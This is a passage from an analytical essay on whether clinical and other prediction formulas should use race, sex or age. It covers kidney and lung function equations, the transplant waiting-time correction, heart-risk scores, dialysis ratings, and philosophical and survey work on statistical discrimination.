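| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new formula replaced an overestimate of kidney function in Black patients with an underestimate of about the same size, and it made a small overestimate in other patients larger. Which error is worse depends on the decision. A low estimate can lead to earlier treatment to protect the kidneys and an earlier place on the transplant list. It can also lead doctors to reduce or stop a drug that the patient needs, and the National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) warns that some Black patients may lose access to chemotherapy and clinical trials.

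For other patients, the danger is a missed diagnosis. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) cites a projection that the new formula would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults. Williams argues that the old formula led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. The pooled American data support that argument, but the African data do not.

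Testing for cystatin C would make the choice less important. The kidneys filter this protein, as they do creatinine, but its level depends less on muscle. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that race was not associated with the accuracy of estimates from cystatin C. Race was useful partly because a better measurement was missing, as with the unrecorded workplace exposures in the first section. The task force recommended wider use of the test, but it costs more than a creatinine test and many laboratories do not offer it.

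Changing a formula does not necessarily change what doctors do. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* describes a study of more than 547,000 adults at Stanford's hospitals and clinics, which adopted the new formula in December 2021. Over almost two years, the rates of referrals and visits to kidney specialists did not change for Black patients or anyone else. Doctors consider more than eGFR when they refer a patient, and patients without insurance or nearby care may not reach a specialist whatever their eGFR.

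### Giving back lost waiting time

The transplant list uses eGFR more rigidly. Patients who have not begun dialysis need a GFR below 20 to earn the waiting time that moves them up the list (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*). Under the 2009 formula, a Black patient's eGFR fell below 20 only when the same blood test would have given a non-Black patient about 17.

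The network that runs American organ transplants banned formulas with a race term in July 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). In January 2023 it also required hospitals to search old records for the date on which each Black candidate would have qualified without the race term, and to credit the candidate with the lost waiting time.

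Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated this policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that they studied 181,314 candidates, of whom 31.1 percent were Black. Hospitals credited 21,119 people with a total of 51,061 years. The median credit was 1.7 years, but the mean works out to 2.4 years because some patients gained far more.

Using an *interrupted time series*, the researchers fit one trend to the transplant rate before the policy and another to the rate afterward, then measured the jump between them at the date of the change. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then fell by 0.1 a month. Among all other candidates, it rose by 0.6, which was not statistically significant, and then fell at the same pace.

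If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the others, since there are more than twice as many of them. The study found no such loss, but the total number of transplants was rising, so other candidates might have gained more without the policy.

Hospitals did not apply the policy at random, so any other change in January 2023 that helped Black candidates would look the same in these data. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* also uses records that begin in January 2022, which leaves only a year of data to estimate the trend before the policy. ConsultantLive reports a secondary result: transplants from dead donors increased among Black candidates, while living-donor transplants did not change significantly. This makes a coincidence less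 likely, because waiting time determines who receives a kidney from a dead donor, while a living donor usually chooses the recipient.

The policy also missed many people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit, and that 7,484 of those who did had received a kidney by the end of the study. Some candidates who received no credit had never qualified for it, but others lacked the paperwork. At the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 104 of the 274 Black patients eligible for review lacked the necessary laboratory records. Patients who had seen doctors regularly were more likely to have old test results, so the remedy probably worked best for those who already had better care.

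The study provides good evidence that the correction helped Black patients get transplants. It is weaker evidence for race-blind formulas in general, because the correction itself used race. Hospitals had to know which candidates were Black to find those the old formula had delayed.

### Lungs, jobs and disability pay

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out. Doctors compare the reading with the average for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. Most devices also adjust for race. According to the National Academies, their software automatically lowers the expected lung size by 10 to 15 percent for Black people and 4 to 6 percent for Asian people, often without the doctor knowing.

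In 2022 an international group of lung specialists published equations that use a weighted average across racial groups instead. Suppose the expected reading is 4.0 liters for a white man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, and the new equation expects 3.7 for both. Their results, as percentages of the expected reading, change in opposite directions:

| Worker | Race-specific equation | Averaged equation |
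|---|---|---|
| Black man who exhales 2.5 liters | 74% | 68% |
| White man who exhales 2.7 liters | 68% | 73% |

The same change can help and harm the same person. The Black man would now qualify for a disability program that pays workers who score below 70 percent, but he would lose his eligibility for a physically demanding job that requires at least 70 percent. The white man would lose the disability payment and become eligible for the job.

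The National Academies cites research by Diao and colleagues (2024), who found that equations with and without race predicted symptoms, new lung disease and death from lung disease about equally well. If so, accuracy can't determine which equation to use, even though switching would change the disease classification, job eligibility or disability pay of millions of people.

The deeper disagreement is over whom a worker should be compared with. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential 1974 study of 244 men who had worked with asbestos. Healthy Black participants had lower average lung readings than healthy white participants, but Black and white men needed the same breathing capacity to reach a given level of exercise. This suggests using the same standard for everyone when deciding whether someone can do a job.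 If pollution or poverty caused some of the difference in readings, a race-specific standard also treats that damage as normal.

The choice of standard also affects who can get compensation. In the 1990s the asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers in Baltimore could not join a lawsuit over damaged lungs because they did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. A judge rejected the argument in 1999. Khazanchi and colleagues favor race-neutral equations and say growing evidence shows that these equations better predict symptoms and hospital stays. They acknowledge that some workers will lose disability pay, and suggest a transition period in which programs still accept the old equations. They also argue that lung readings are a poor measure of disability whichever equation is used.

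### Why heart-risk formulas dropped race and kept sex

The race term in the older heart-risk formulas worked in the opposite direction from the one in the kidney formula. The pooled cohort equations of 2013 estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, with separate equations for Black and white women and men. According to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, they give Black patients a higher risk than others with the same inputs, which may lead doctors to prescribe them more statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Removing race could therefore reduce treatment for Black patients, whereas in kidney care it increased treatment.

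In March 2026, American heart guidelines replaced these equations with a set called PREVENT. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the physician LaShyra Nolen welcomes the change and explains that the developers used data on 6 million people and added kidney health and zip code as predictors. PREVENT does not use race, but it still has separate equations for women and men.

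One defense of this difference is that sex is biological and race is a social category, a distinction Umeukeje and colleagues make about the kidney formulas. But the origin of a difference in illness does not determine whether a doctor needs to know about it. Social categories can predict illness through real causes, such as poverty or discrimination, and a patient with narrowed arteries needs treatment whatever narrowed them. Some of the difference in heart disease between women and men may also have social causes, such as smoking.

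There are better reasons to treat race and sex differently. A formula's inputs need to mean the same thing wherever doctors use it, and the race term in the kidney formula did not keep its meaning outside the United States. Using race may also encourage doctors and patients to believe that races are biologically distinct. Most importantly, other measurements may replace race but not sex. Researchers can test this by adding race back to PREVENT, then removing sex, and checking each time whether predicted risks match actual outcomes within every group.

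Extra measurements do not always replace race. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) fitted a race-blind diabetes model to data on about 18,000 Americans, using age and body mass index. Among Asian patients whose predicted risk was 1 percent, about 2 percent had diabetes. The model remained poorly calibrated for some groups even after they added family history, income, insurance and several body measurements.

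### How many decisions race would change

Poor calibration does little harm if it rarely changes what a doctor does. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, tested how often it changes decisions about heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. For each disease, they built a blind version of a recommended formula that uses race. They calculated a patient's risk as if the patient were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, then averaged the four results, weighting each by the chance that someone with the patient's other characteristics belonged to that group. The ideal blind model of the previous section uses the same weights.

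The race-blind versions were substantially miscalibrated. They underestimated Black patients' risks of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian patients' risks of breast and lung cancer and Hispanic patients' risk of lung cancer. Risk estimates for white patients hardly changed, because they are the majority and dominate the average.

To measure the harm, the researchers set the benefit of treating someone who has or will develop the disease at 1 and the cost of treating anyone at c. For a patient with risk r, the expected gain from treatment is

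r(1 − c) − (1 − r)c = r − c.

Treatment is worthwhile when r is greater than the cost, c. The recommended threshold of 7.5 percent for statins therefore implies that c is 0.075.

Suppose a man's risk of heart disease is 10 percent if he is Black and 7 percent if he is white, and his other characteristics imply a 20 percent chance that he is Black. If race is left out, his predicted risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6 percent. This is above the 7.5 percent threshold for statins, so his doctor recommends them. If he is white, that is a mistake, but the expected loss is only 0.075 − 0.07 = 0.005 of the benefit of treating one person who needs the drug, so it would take 200 such mistakes to cancel out that benefit.

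| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment or screening | Statins | Preventive drugs | CT scan |
| Risk threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2.0% |
| Patients with the same decision under both models | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit of the blind model, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Additional net benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

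For heart disease, the gain was 2.0 per 10,000 people. Decisions changed for 2 percent of patients, so the gain averaged about 0.01 for each of them. Their risks were therefore only about 1 percentage point from the threshold on average, where treatment makes little difference either way. Groups with the worst predictions gained more, but the gain was at most 17 per 10,000 people in every group.

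These figures measure what race adds if the race-aware formulas are correct, as Coots and colleagues assume. If the diagnoses contain label bias, the apparent benefit may be a harm. The researchers also averaged existing formulas because they could not train new race-blind ones. A new model with better inputs might do better, although their earlier diabetes study found that a race-blind model trained directly on the data also had poor calibration and small losses. Small gains per person can also add up. Across 50 million adults, a gain of 2.0 per 10,000 equals the full benefit of treating 10,000 people who need it.

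Using race adds more benefit when treatment is scarce. Suppose there are only enough statins for people whose predicted risk exceeds 12 percent, about a quarter of the patients. Someone with a true risk of 14 percent and a blind prediction of 11 percent would not get them. That person loses 0.14 − 0.075 = 0.065, or 13 times as much as in the mistake above, because the cutoff is far above the 7.5 percent risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Using race also changes the decision for more patients. In this example, Coots and colleagues estimate that it would raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533 under the blind model.

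Whether a formula should include race therefore depends partly on how doctors will use it. If doctor and patient are deciding together about a drug that anyone can have, leaving race out does little harm, and patients' trust may matter more. If doctors use the formula to decide who gets a scarce treatment, the same prediction errors can do much more damage. Economists such as Charles Manski defend using race because it makes predictions more accurate, but these results show that a large gain in accuracy may bring only a small gain in health.

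### When race makes up for poor records

Race can improve a prediction even when a disease is equally common in every group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson argue this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), using family history of colorectal cancer. A patient whose relatives had little access to doctors may not know that one of them had the disease, and the record will then show no family history.

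Suppose that in each of two groups, the 20 percent of people with a family history have a 6 percent risk of the cancer and everyone else has a 2 percent risk, so both groups have an overall risk of 2.8 percent. Group A's records are complete, but group B's include only half of the family histories. People with no recorded history have a 2 percent risk in group A and a 2.4 percent risk in group B, because one in nine of those in group B actually has a family history.

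If the groups are the same size, a race-blind model gives everyone without a recorded family history a risk of about 2.2 percent. With a screening threshold of 2.3 percent, it recommends screening none of them. A race-aware model recommends screening those in group B, including the people whose family history is missing from the record. Race is useful here only because group B's records are less reliable.

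This argument applies to errors in the inputs. Label bias can have the opposite effect, because a race-aware model may recommend less screening for a group whose cancers doctors already miss. Researchers therefore need to know which groups have less accurate inputs and which have less accurate labels before they add race to a formula.

### Rating a clinic

Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people and many patients with kidney failure, also uses race when it rates dialysis centers. It adjusts each center's death rate for patient characteristics so that centers with sicker patients don't automatically get worse ratings. In July 2025 Medicare stopped collecting race and ethnicity on the form that centers fill out when a patient starts treatment. It is not yet clear how Medicare will calculate the ratings without this information.

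Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation, published that November, of how removing race and ethnicity might change dialysis centers' ratings. Researchers used data from 2017 to 2020 to rate the same care at 6,895 centers twice, first with them in the model and then without. Removing them moved 27 percent of the centers with the highest shares of Black patients and nearly 22 percent of those with the most socially disadvantaged patients into a better category. About 15 percent of the centers with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one.

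Suppose 20 patients die at a center where the model with race predicts 17 deaths and the model without race predicts 20. Under the first model, the center had 18 percent more deaths than predicted and looks worse than average, while under the second it looks average. The improvement at centers with many Black patients suggests that the model with race predicted fewer deaths among Black patients than among otherwise similar patients, which set a stricter standard for those centers.

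A doctor estimating a patient's risk can use anything that makes the estimate more accurate, but a clinic's rating has to separate the deaths the clinic could have prevented from those it could not. If patients of one race die more often because clinics treat them badly, a model that includes race will count those deaths as expected and rate the clinics too favorably, even though it may predict deaths more accurately. If they die more often because they arrive sicker in ways the records do not show, a model without race will rate the clinics too harshly for conditions they did not cause.

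Medicare's decision also went further than the change to the kidney formula. A laboratory can leave race out of its calculation while the hospital keeps it in the patient's file, and those records later let transplant centers find the people whom the old formula had delayed. For patients who start dialysis now, researchers will need another source of data on race to repeat the comparison or to check whether a center's Black and white patients survive equally well.

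## Can it be wrong to use an attribute that predicts accurately?

Many objections to using race or sex in a prediction are objections to bad data, such as arrest records that depend on where police patrol. Better data would answer them. Philosophers who write about statistical discrimination ask whether using the attribute can be wrong even when it does make the prediction more accurate.

Three cases are useful for testing the arguments:

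- A doctor uses a patient's sex, along with blood pressure, cholesterol and age, to estimate the risk of a heart attack and decide whether to recommend statins.
- A judge uses a defendant's race, along with the charges and criminal record, to estimate the chance that the defendant will miss a court date, and detains the defendants with the highest risk.
- A car insurer uses a driver's age to set the premium. Suppose that 10 percent of 19-year-olds and 6 percent of 45-year-olds make a claim each year, and that the average claim is $5,000. The insurer expects to pay $500 for each younger driver and $300 for each older one, and charges them those amounts.

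If the attribute improves the prediction in all three cases, many people would still accept the heart score, reject the use of race in bail and put up with the age premium. A good argument should either explain these reactions or give people a reason to change them.

### The case for using it

The economist Charles Manski defends the use of any attribute that predicts illness. The argument of Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, runs roughly as follows:

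1. A doctor should choose the treatment that does each patient the most good, given what the doctor can observe.
2. The best treatment depends on the patient's risk.
3. Knowing the attribute changes the estimated risk enough to change the best treatment for some patients.
4. Leaving the attribute out therefore makes care worse for those patients, and on average improves it for no group.

Suppose statins are worthwhile above a risk of 7.5 percent. Among patients with fairly good test results, men have a 9 percent risk and women 5 percent. Among patients with slightly worse results, the risks are 10 and 6 percent. If each group has equal numbers of men and women, a score that omits sex puts everyone with the good results at 7 percent and everyone with the worse results at 8. The doctor then fails to treat the men with the good results, who need statins, and treats the women with the worse results,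 who don't. Both sexes get worse care. For the same reason, Manski concludes that race-free assessment "would harm patients of all races."

Manski thinks an attribute can be used to predict an illness even if it does not cause the illness. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer to predict the disease, although relatives share both genes and surroundings and nobody knows how much each contributes. By the same reasoning, a doctor can use race without deciding whether it is a biological or a social category.

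Manski's argument depends on an assumption he states openly, that one patient's treatment does not affect anyone else. This is reasonable for statins, so the argument supports the heart score. The assumption is false for bail, where a judge detains one person for the benefit of others, and for insurance, so the argument does not settle those cases. If the insurer charged everyone $400, each 19-year-old would save $100 and each 45-year-old would pay $100 more. Accurate pricing therefore helps one group at the other's expense, and justifying it requires a further premise about who ought to pay.

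The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues more generally in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that every prediction about a person relies on what happened to similar people. A doctor takes a high cholesterol reading seriously because other people with high readings had more heart attacks. If generalizing from a group were wrong in itself, using cholesterol, a criminal record or a history of speeding tickets would also be wrong. People who object to using race or sex but not these attributes therefore need a further reason. They cannot simply assume that the decision-maker is prejudiced. As Hinsch points out in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, statistical discrimination need not involve false beliefs or objectionable attitudes.

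Schauer also thinks that fairness sometimes requires people to ignore real differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airport security, which scans everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. This is acceptable partly because everyone shares the inconvenience. Schauer's argument therefore allows objections to particular generalizations, as long as the objection isn't simply that they are generalizations.

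### Treating people as individuals

An employer might avoid hiring young women because, on average, they are more likely than men to leave a job to raise children. *Differences that make a difference* imagines the reply of an ambitious woman who has never considered leaving: "Don't judge me by my group!" Her complaint can be put as an argument:

1. People shape their own lives through their choices, and respect for them requires others to take those choices into account.
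2. A decision based on a group average ignores the choices that set a person apart from the group.
3. Such a decision therefore fails to respect the person.

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson defends a modest version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts generalizations about race and sex if the decision-maker also pays attention to how a person's own choices distinguish them from the group. A judge who considers a defendant's race fails this test if she ignores his ten years of kept court dates, but may pass if she gives proper weight to both.

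Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, another philosopher of discrimination, doubts that judging people as individuals differs sharply from judging them by statistics. A defendant's ten years of kept court dates are reassuring only because most people with such records keep appearing. Facts about an individual narrow the group a decision-maker compares that person with, but the decision-maker still relies on the comparison.

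In the insurance case, evidence about individual drivers makes age less useful as a predictor. Suppose that, at any age, careless drivers have a 30 percent chance of making a claim each year and careful drivers have a 5 percent chance. If 20 percent of 19-year-olds and 4 percent of 45-year-olds are careless, the averages are 10 and 6 percent, as before. Drivers who have gone three years without a claim are less likely to be careless, so their estimated risk falls to 7.3 percent if they started at 19 and 5.4 percent if they started at 45. The difference between the two groups shrinks from 4 percentage points to about 2. If the insurer could observe each person's driving directly, perhaps with a device that records speed and braking, age would add nothing to the prediction.

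Eidelson's view is therefore most useful as a demand for better evidence about conduct. It makes the age premium reasonable for a new driver and harder to defend each year after that. The doctor can meet the demand by asking the patient about smoking and exercise, and still use sex as a predictor. The judge has to consider the defendant's own record but can still use race as well, so anyone who thinks race should never count against a defendant needs a different argument.

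### Adding to an earlier injustice

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman provides one. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, describes Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Women who have suffered abuse are more likely to die in the next year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices will charge Amy more. The abuse has already hurt her physically and emotionally, and now it costs her money too. Hellman's argument is:

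1. An action compounds an injustice when it makes the harm to the victim worse and when the person acting takes the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for the action.
2. Compounding an injustice is a moral reason against an action, although stronger reasons may outweigh it.
3. Some accurate predictors are injustices, or the effects of injustices.
4. There is therefore a moral reason not to burden people on the basis of those predictors.

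Hellman also applies this to ordinary qualifications. Aliyah went to a school that received an unjustly small share of public money, and she lacks the skills that an employer wants. An employer who rejects her for lacking those skills compounds the injustice, even without knowing about the school. By contrast, someone who opens a shop near a rival that is struggling after a robbery may worsen the rival's losses, but compounds the injustice only if the robbery or its effects were a reason for opening there.

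Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that Hellman's principle applies to too many cases. Suppose a state gives prisoners a personality test before deciding whom to release early, and one prisoner's results show a tendency to violence that comes from childhood abuse. The state would care about that tendency even in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner the same as any other who is equally dangerous, equally badly off and equally responsible for their situation. Amy's case seems worse for two other reasons: the insurer adds to the burdens of someone who is already badly off, and it appears to accept abuse by treating it as just another pricing factor. Hellman has replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

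The disagreement matters more for Aliyah than for the defendant. An employer would need skilled workers even in a perfectly just society, but race would probably not predict missed court dates in a society without unequal policing or racial differences in poverty. A judge who counts race against a defendant is therefore relying on the injustice itself, so both Hellman's principle and Eidelson's narrower worry about exploiting injustice apply. Neither applies to the age premium, because nobody wronged young drivers by making them inexperienced. They don't apply to the heart score either, even if some of the difference between men and women has unjust causes, because the doctor uses a higher risk as a reason to help.

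Eidelson's own objection is to the consequences of accurate prediction. In the United States, wealth and opportunity are strongly patterned by race, and this pattern itself causes further harm. If employers expect less of Black applicants, those applicants have less reason to invest in training, which then confirms the employers' expectations. Because many neighborhoods and social networks are segregated, one person's setback also tends to hurt others in the same group. Choosing the candidates most likely to succeed will usually continue the pattern, and Eidelson says this would be true even if the predictions were perfect.

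This objection does not always favor blind models, because an accurate blind model can reproduce the same pattern through features such as income. An aware model can either reduce or increase the disparity. In the New York bail simulation described earlier, leaving race out led to the release of more Black defendants, but in a city where police often arrest Black people for minor offenses, including race might have that effect instead. Eidelson also accepts that a well-meant change can backfire. If a bank relaxes its lending rules and many of the new borrowers lose their homes, the group may be worse off than under the original rules.

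People who want to reduce inequality also have to decide which inequality they mean. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, cites a proof by the economist Jeff Dominitz about police searches for drugs. If crime rates differ between races, the police cannot both detain the same share of innocent people in each group and catch the same share of guilty ones.

### Insult and lack of choice

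Some uses of an attribute seem wrong even when they don't add to an earlier injustice against the person. Eidelson imagines a wealthy woman who recently moved from Africa to the United States and has suffered little from American racism. An employer rejects her because of the average qualifications of Black candidates. The rejection still seems objectionable, even though she has no earlier disadvantage that it could make worse.

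A natural explanation of why using an accurate predictor can be wrong is that the decision is insulting. Public decisions express attitudes toward the people they affect. In a society with a history of racial discrimination, counting someone's race against them expresses acceptance of their group's lower position. People can legitimately complain when an employer or a court treats them this way, even if the statistics are right.

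The difficulty is that the meaning of an act depends on shared conventions, which vary and can change. Few patients feel insulted when a heart-risk form asks for their sex, and few drivers think an age premium marks them as inferior. Manski acknowledges that some patients object to the use of race because they fear doctors will misuse it, and calls the fear understandable, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to let it prevent better care. Manski knows of no research on how many Americans share the objection or would drop it if the health benefits were large enough. A doctor can at least ask whether a patient objects, but a defendant cannot opt out of a bail decision. A court could avoid the insult only by hiding its reasons, which would also make mistakes harder to challenge.

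A related objection is that nobody chooses their race, sex or age. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, quote former US attorney general Eric Holder, who warned that basing criminal sentences on "static factors and immutable characteristics" may worsen unjust disparities. The moral argument is that people should not suffer for what they cannot control, so decision-makers should not use these attributes against them.

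People don't choose a family history of heart disease, but a doctor who ignored it would be negligent. The objection to using attributes people didn't choose is plausible only when the decision imposes a burden, and even then age is a special case, because every older driver was once young. If everyone pays $500 a year for car insurance when young and $300 later, people who drive at the same ages pay the same total over their lives. Someone who pays more because of race usually pays more for life.

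Replacing unchosen attributes with chosen ones is also only a partial solution, because attributes that seem chosen can depend on things a person didn't choose. An arrest record depends on what a person does, but also on how closely the police watch their neighborhood.

### Can a belief supported by evidence wrong someone?

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. The philosopher Tamar Gendler discusses the incident in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011). If nine in ten Black men in the building that night worked there, the woman's belief that Franklin did too would have been well supported, although it was false.

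The philosopher Rima Basu argues that people can wrong one another by what they believe as well as by what they do. Applied to Franklin, the argument is:

1. People owe it to others to take care in how they think of them.
2. To conclude from a man's race that he is a servant is to think of him carelessly, as an example of a type.
3. The belief therefore wrongs him, even if it was probably true and the believer never acts on it.

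Some philosophers add that a belief needs stronger evidence when it carries moral risk. On this view, called *moral encroachment*, a nine-in-ten chance of being right might justify a belief about the weather but not this belief about Franklin.

Gendler emphasizes that in a society divided by race, people who avoid such beliefs by ignoring facts about how groups differ lose relevant information. People who learn these facts have to work constantly to control the stereotypes that come with them. Losing that information can be serious in medicine. In the two-group example at the start, a doctor who ignored the groups' base rates would overstate the risk in one group and understate it in the other.

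The dispute is less of a problem for risk scores, because someone can assign a risk to an outcome without believing it will happen. A doctor who gives a man a 9 percent risk of a heart attack does not believe he will have one, and an insurer can charge a 19-year-old for a 10 percent risk of a claim while expecting none. The danger comes when an official turns a number into a judgment of character. A defendant with a 20 percent chance of missing court will probably appear, but a judge who sees only the label "high risk" may start to think of the defendant as someone who runs away. Basu's argument gives courts a good reason to report probabilities instead of labels. Whether a judge may detain someone because of the number is a question about action, which the earlier arguments are more useful for answering.

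### Changing the facts

The three cases differ in several ways that affect whether using the attribute is acceptable:

| | Sex in a heart score | Race in a bail decision | Age in car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a high score | Offer of treatment | Detention | Higher price |
| Who suffers if the score is too high | The patient, through unnecessary treatment | The defendant, who loses their freedom | The driver, who pays too much |
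| Who suffers if it is too low | The same patient | The court and the public | Other customers |
| Possible better measure | Scans of the arteries | The defendant's record of appearing in court | A record of how the person drives |
| Does injustice explain the difference? | Perhaps in part | Probably to a large extent | No |

Changing one of these facts can change whether using the attribute is wrong. Suppose a court used its risk score to offer defendants reminders and free rides instead of deciding whom to detain. A mistaken high score would then give someone an unnecessary ride, and using race would be much easier to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about COMPAS, whose higher rate of false positives among Black defendants seems unfair when the result is jail but not when it is a helpful service. The difference shrinks if the service has few places,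 because a place given by mistake then leaves someone else without one.

The heart score is harder to defend if a life insurer uses it. A man whose score is higher because of his sex pays more and gets no treatment in return, so Manski's argument from the patient's own interest no longer applies. The age premium also loses most of its justification once a car insurer can measure driving cheaply, although drivers may dislike having it record every trip.

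An error can also harm one group more than another. An hourly worker may lose a job after a week in jail, while a salaried worker may lose only some vacation. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Robert Long, who argues that decision-makers should set different thresholds when errors harm one group more. On this view, a decision-maker might need to know someone's group even if group membership predicted nothing.

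### What people think once they know the consequences

Nyarko and colleagues tested whether people oppose the use of race and gender on principle or because they expect it to harm disadvantaged groups. In July 2020 they surveyed 1,009 American adults, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Half considered race and the other half gender. Participants chose between a tool that used the attribute and one that ignored it for deciding which defendants to release before trial, and said whether their preference was strong or slight.

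The researchers randomly varied what people read first. A control group of 126 received no further information. Another 120 read a short passage in which experts argued that a blind tool could harm Black or female defendants. According to the version about race, police often arrest Black men for minor offenses and let white men go, so three earlier arrests suggest less danger when the defendant is Black than when he is white, and a blind tool misses this difference. According to the version about gender, women are less likely than men to commit violent crimes.

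In the control group, 90 percent preferred the race-blind tool (76 percent strongly, if that share is of everyone asked), and 65 percent preferred the gender-blind one. The researchers scored answers from −3 (strong preference for the blind tool) to +3 (strong preference for the aware one), and the figures for race imply an average of about −2.2. Among people who read the passage, the averages for both race and gender were close to zero, so the passage moved opinion on race by about 2 points on a scale that spans 6. The effect for gender was smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), with about 60 people in each group. Surveys of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers found similar shifts.

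Another 613 people saw invented results instead of the passage. In these results, the blind tool always released half of each group, while the aware tool released between 30 and 70 percent of Black or female defendants. Support for the aware tool rose with the share of these defendants it released. People who learned that the aware tool would release fewer Black defendants gave almost the same answers as people who received no information, which suggests that many people expect a tool that uses race to hurt Black defendants.

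Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people see blindness as a means to better outcomes and not as an absolute duty. Their evidence that people don't see it as an absolute duty is stronger than their evidence that people value it for its outcomes. In the passage about race, participants read that the blind tool was inaccurate as well as harmful, and many of those who preferred the aware tool explained that it would make better predictions. Only two clearly mentioned the higher release rate. The invented results, which did not cover accuracy, never raised support for using race as much as the passage did, even when the aware tool released 70 percent of Black defendants. An earlier survey of 100 online workers, which the researchers cite, also suggests that accuracy affects support. The share who considered it fair to use race rose from 21 to 42 percent when they were told that race would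 make predictions more accurate.

The passage also gave only one side of the argument, and nobody received information about public safety. An average near zero means people were divided or unsure. The survey therefore suggests that opposition can soften, but it is weaker evidence that the public would support a race-aware bail tool.

### Why schools might keep the data out of the model

Schools and colleges use predictive models to find students who may drop out, usually in order to help them. Although the purpose is to help, as it is in medicine, Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues argue against using every accurate predictor. In *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, they say schools should use data on race, sex and similar attributes to check whether a model is fair, but not to make its predictions.

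Their main reason is that a counselor needs to know what to do. A student's frequent absences suggest a response, but membership in a group with a high dropout rate does not. The heart score is different because statins can help regardless of what raised the patient's risk, while the right help for a struggling student depends on the cause. A model that relies on fixed attributes may also keep a student's predicted risk high after the school has solved the problem.

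Baker and colleagues add that including an attribute can hide the importance of causes that a school can change. Their example is homelessness, which makes students more likely to miss school and also more likely to drop out for other reasons. But leaving the attribute out creates the opposite error, because it exaggerates the effect of those causes. Suppose that frequent absence raises the risk of dropping out by 10 percentage points and homelessness raises it by 20. If half of frequently absent students are homeless, compared with a tenth of the others, a model without homelessness will show an 18-point difference between absent students and the rest. That model may direct counselors to attendance, which they can change, but ending a student's frequent absence would lower the risk by only 10 points.

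Their point about label bias is more convincing. They describe a model that predicted course grades better when it included race. Among students with the same assignment grades and participation, those from a disadvantaged racial group received lower course grades. If the teachers were biased, the model was accurately predicting their bias. Telling those teachers that the students were "at risk" would not help, and might encourage the low expectations that caused the problem.

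The categories can also be too crude. In Seattle, nearly 40 percent of students whom schools record as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home. A prediction based on the category may fit neither children of recent immigrants nor children whose families have lived in the country for generations. Students from advantaged groups can be harmed too. A wealthy white student who is failing several classes may receive a reassuring score and miss out on help.

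Other researchers argue that leaving race out is a form of color-blindness that conceals racism. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec argued this in their study of college dropout, even though including sensitive attributes hardly changed their model's performance. Baker and colleagues reply that including race can also conceal racism. An administrator who sees race listed among the reasons for a student's risk may blame the student's culture instead of asking whether the school punishes Black students more harshly.

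They are less worried when the stakes are low or the student makes the final choice. For example, a system that recommends colleges might suggest one with a good record of supporting students whose parents did not attend college to students in that group. They are more worried about admissions, where a model that predicts success could exclude groups that earlier disadvantages have held back.

Their position is strongest when a counselor will read the prediction and choose a response. It is weaker when a school has one program that works for everyone but too few places, because then it mainly needs to know which students are at greatest risk. Either way, a school that follows their advice still has to record its students' race and sex to find out whether the model misses more struggling students in one group than in another.

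## What does the law allow?

Baker and colleagues want schools to use data on race to check their models but not to make predictions. American law makes similar distinctions, which depend on two ideas of discrimination.

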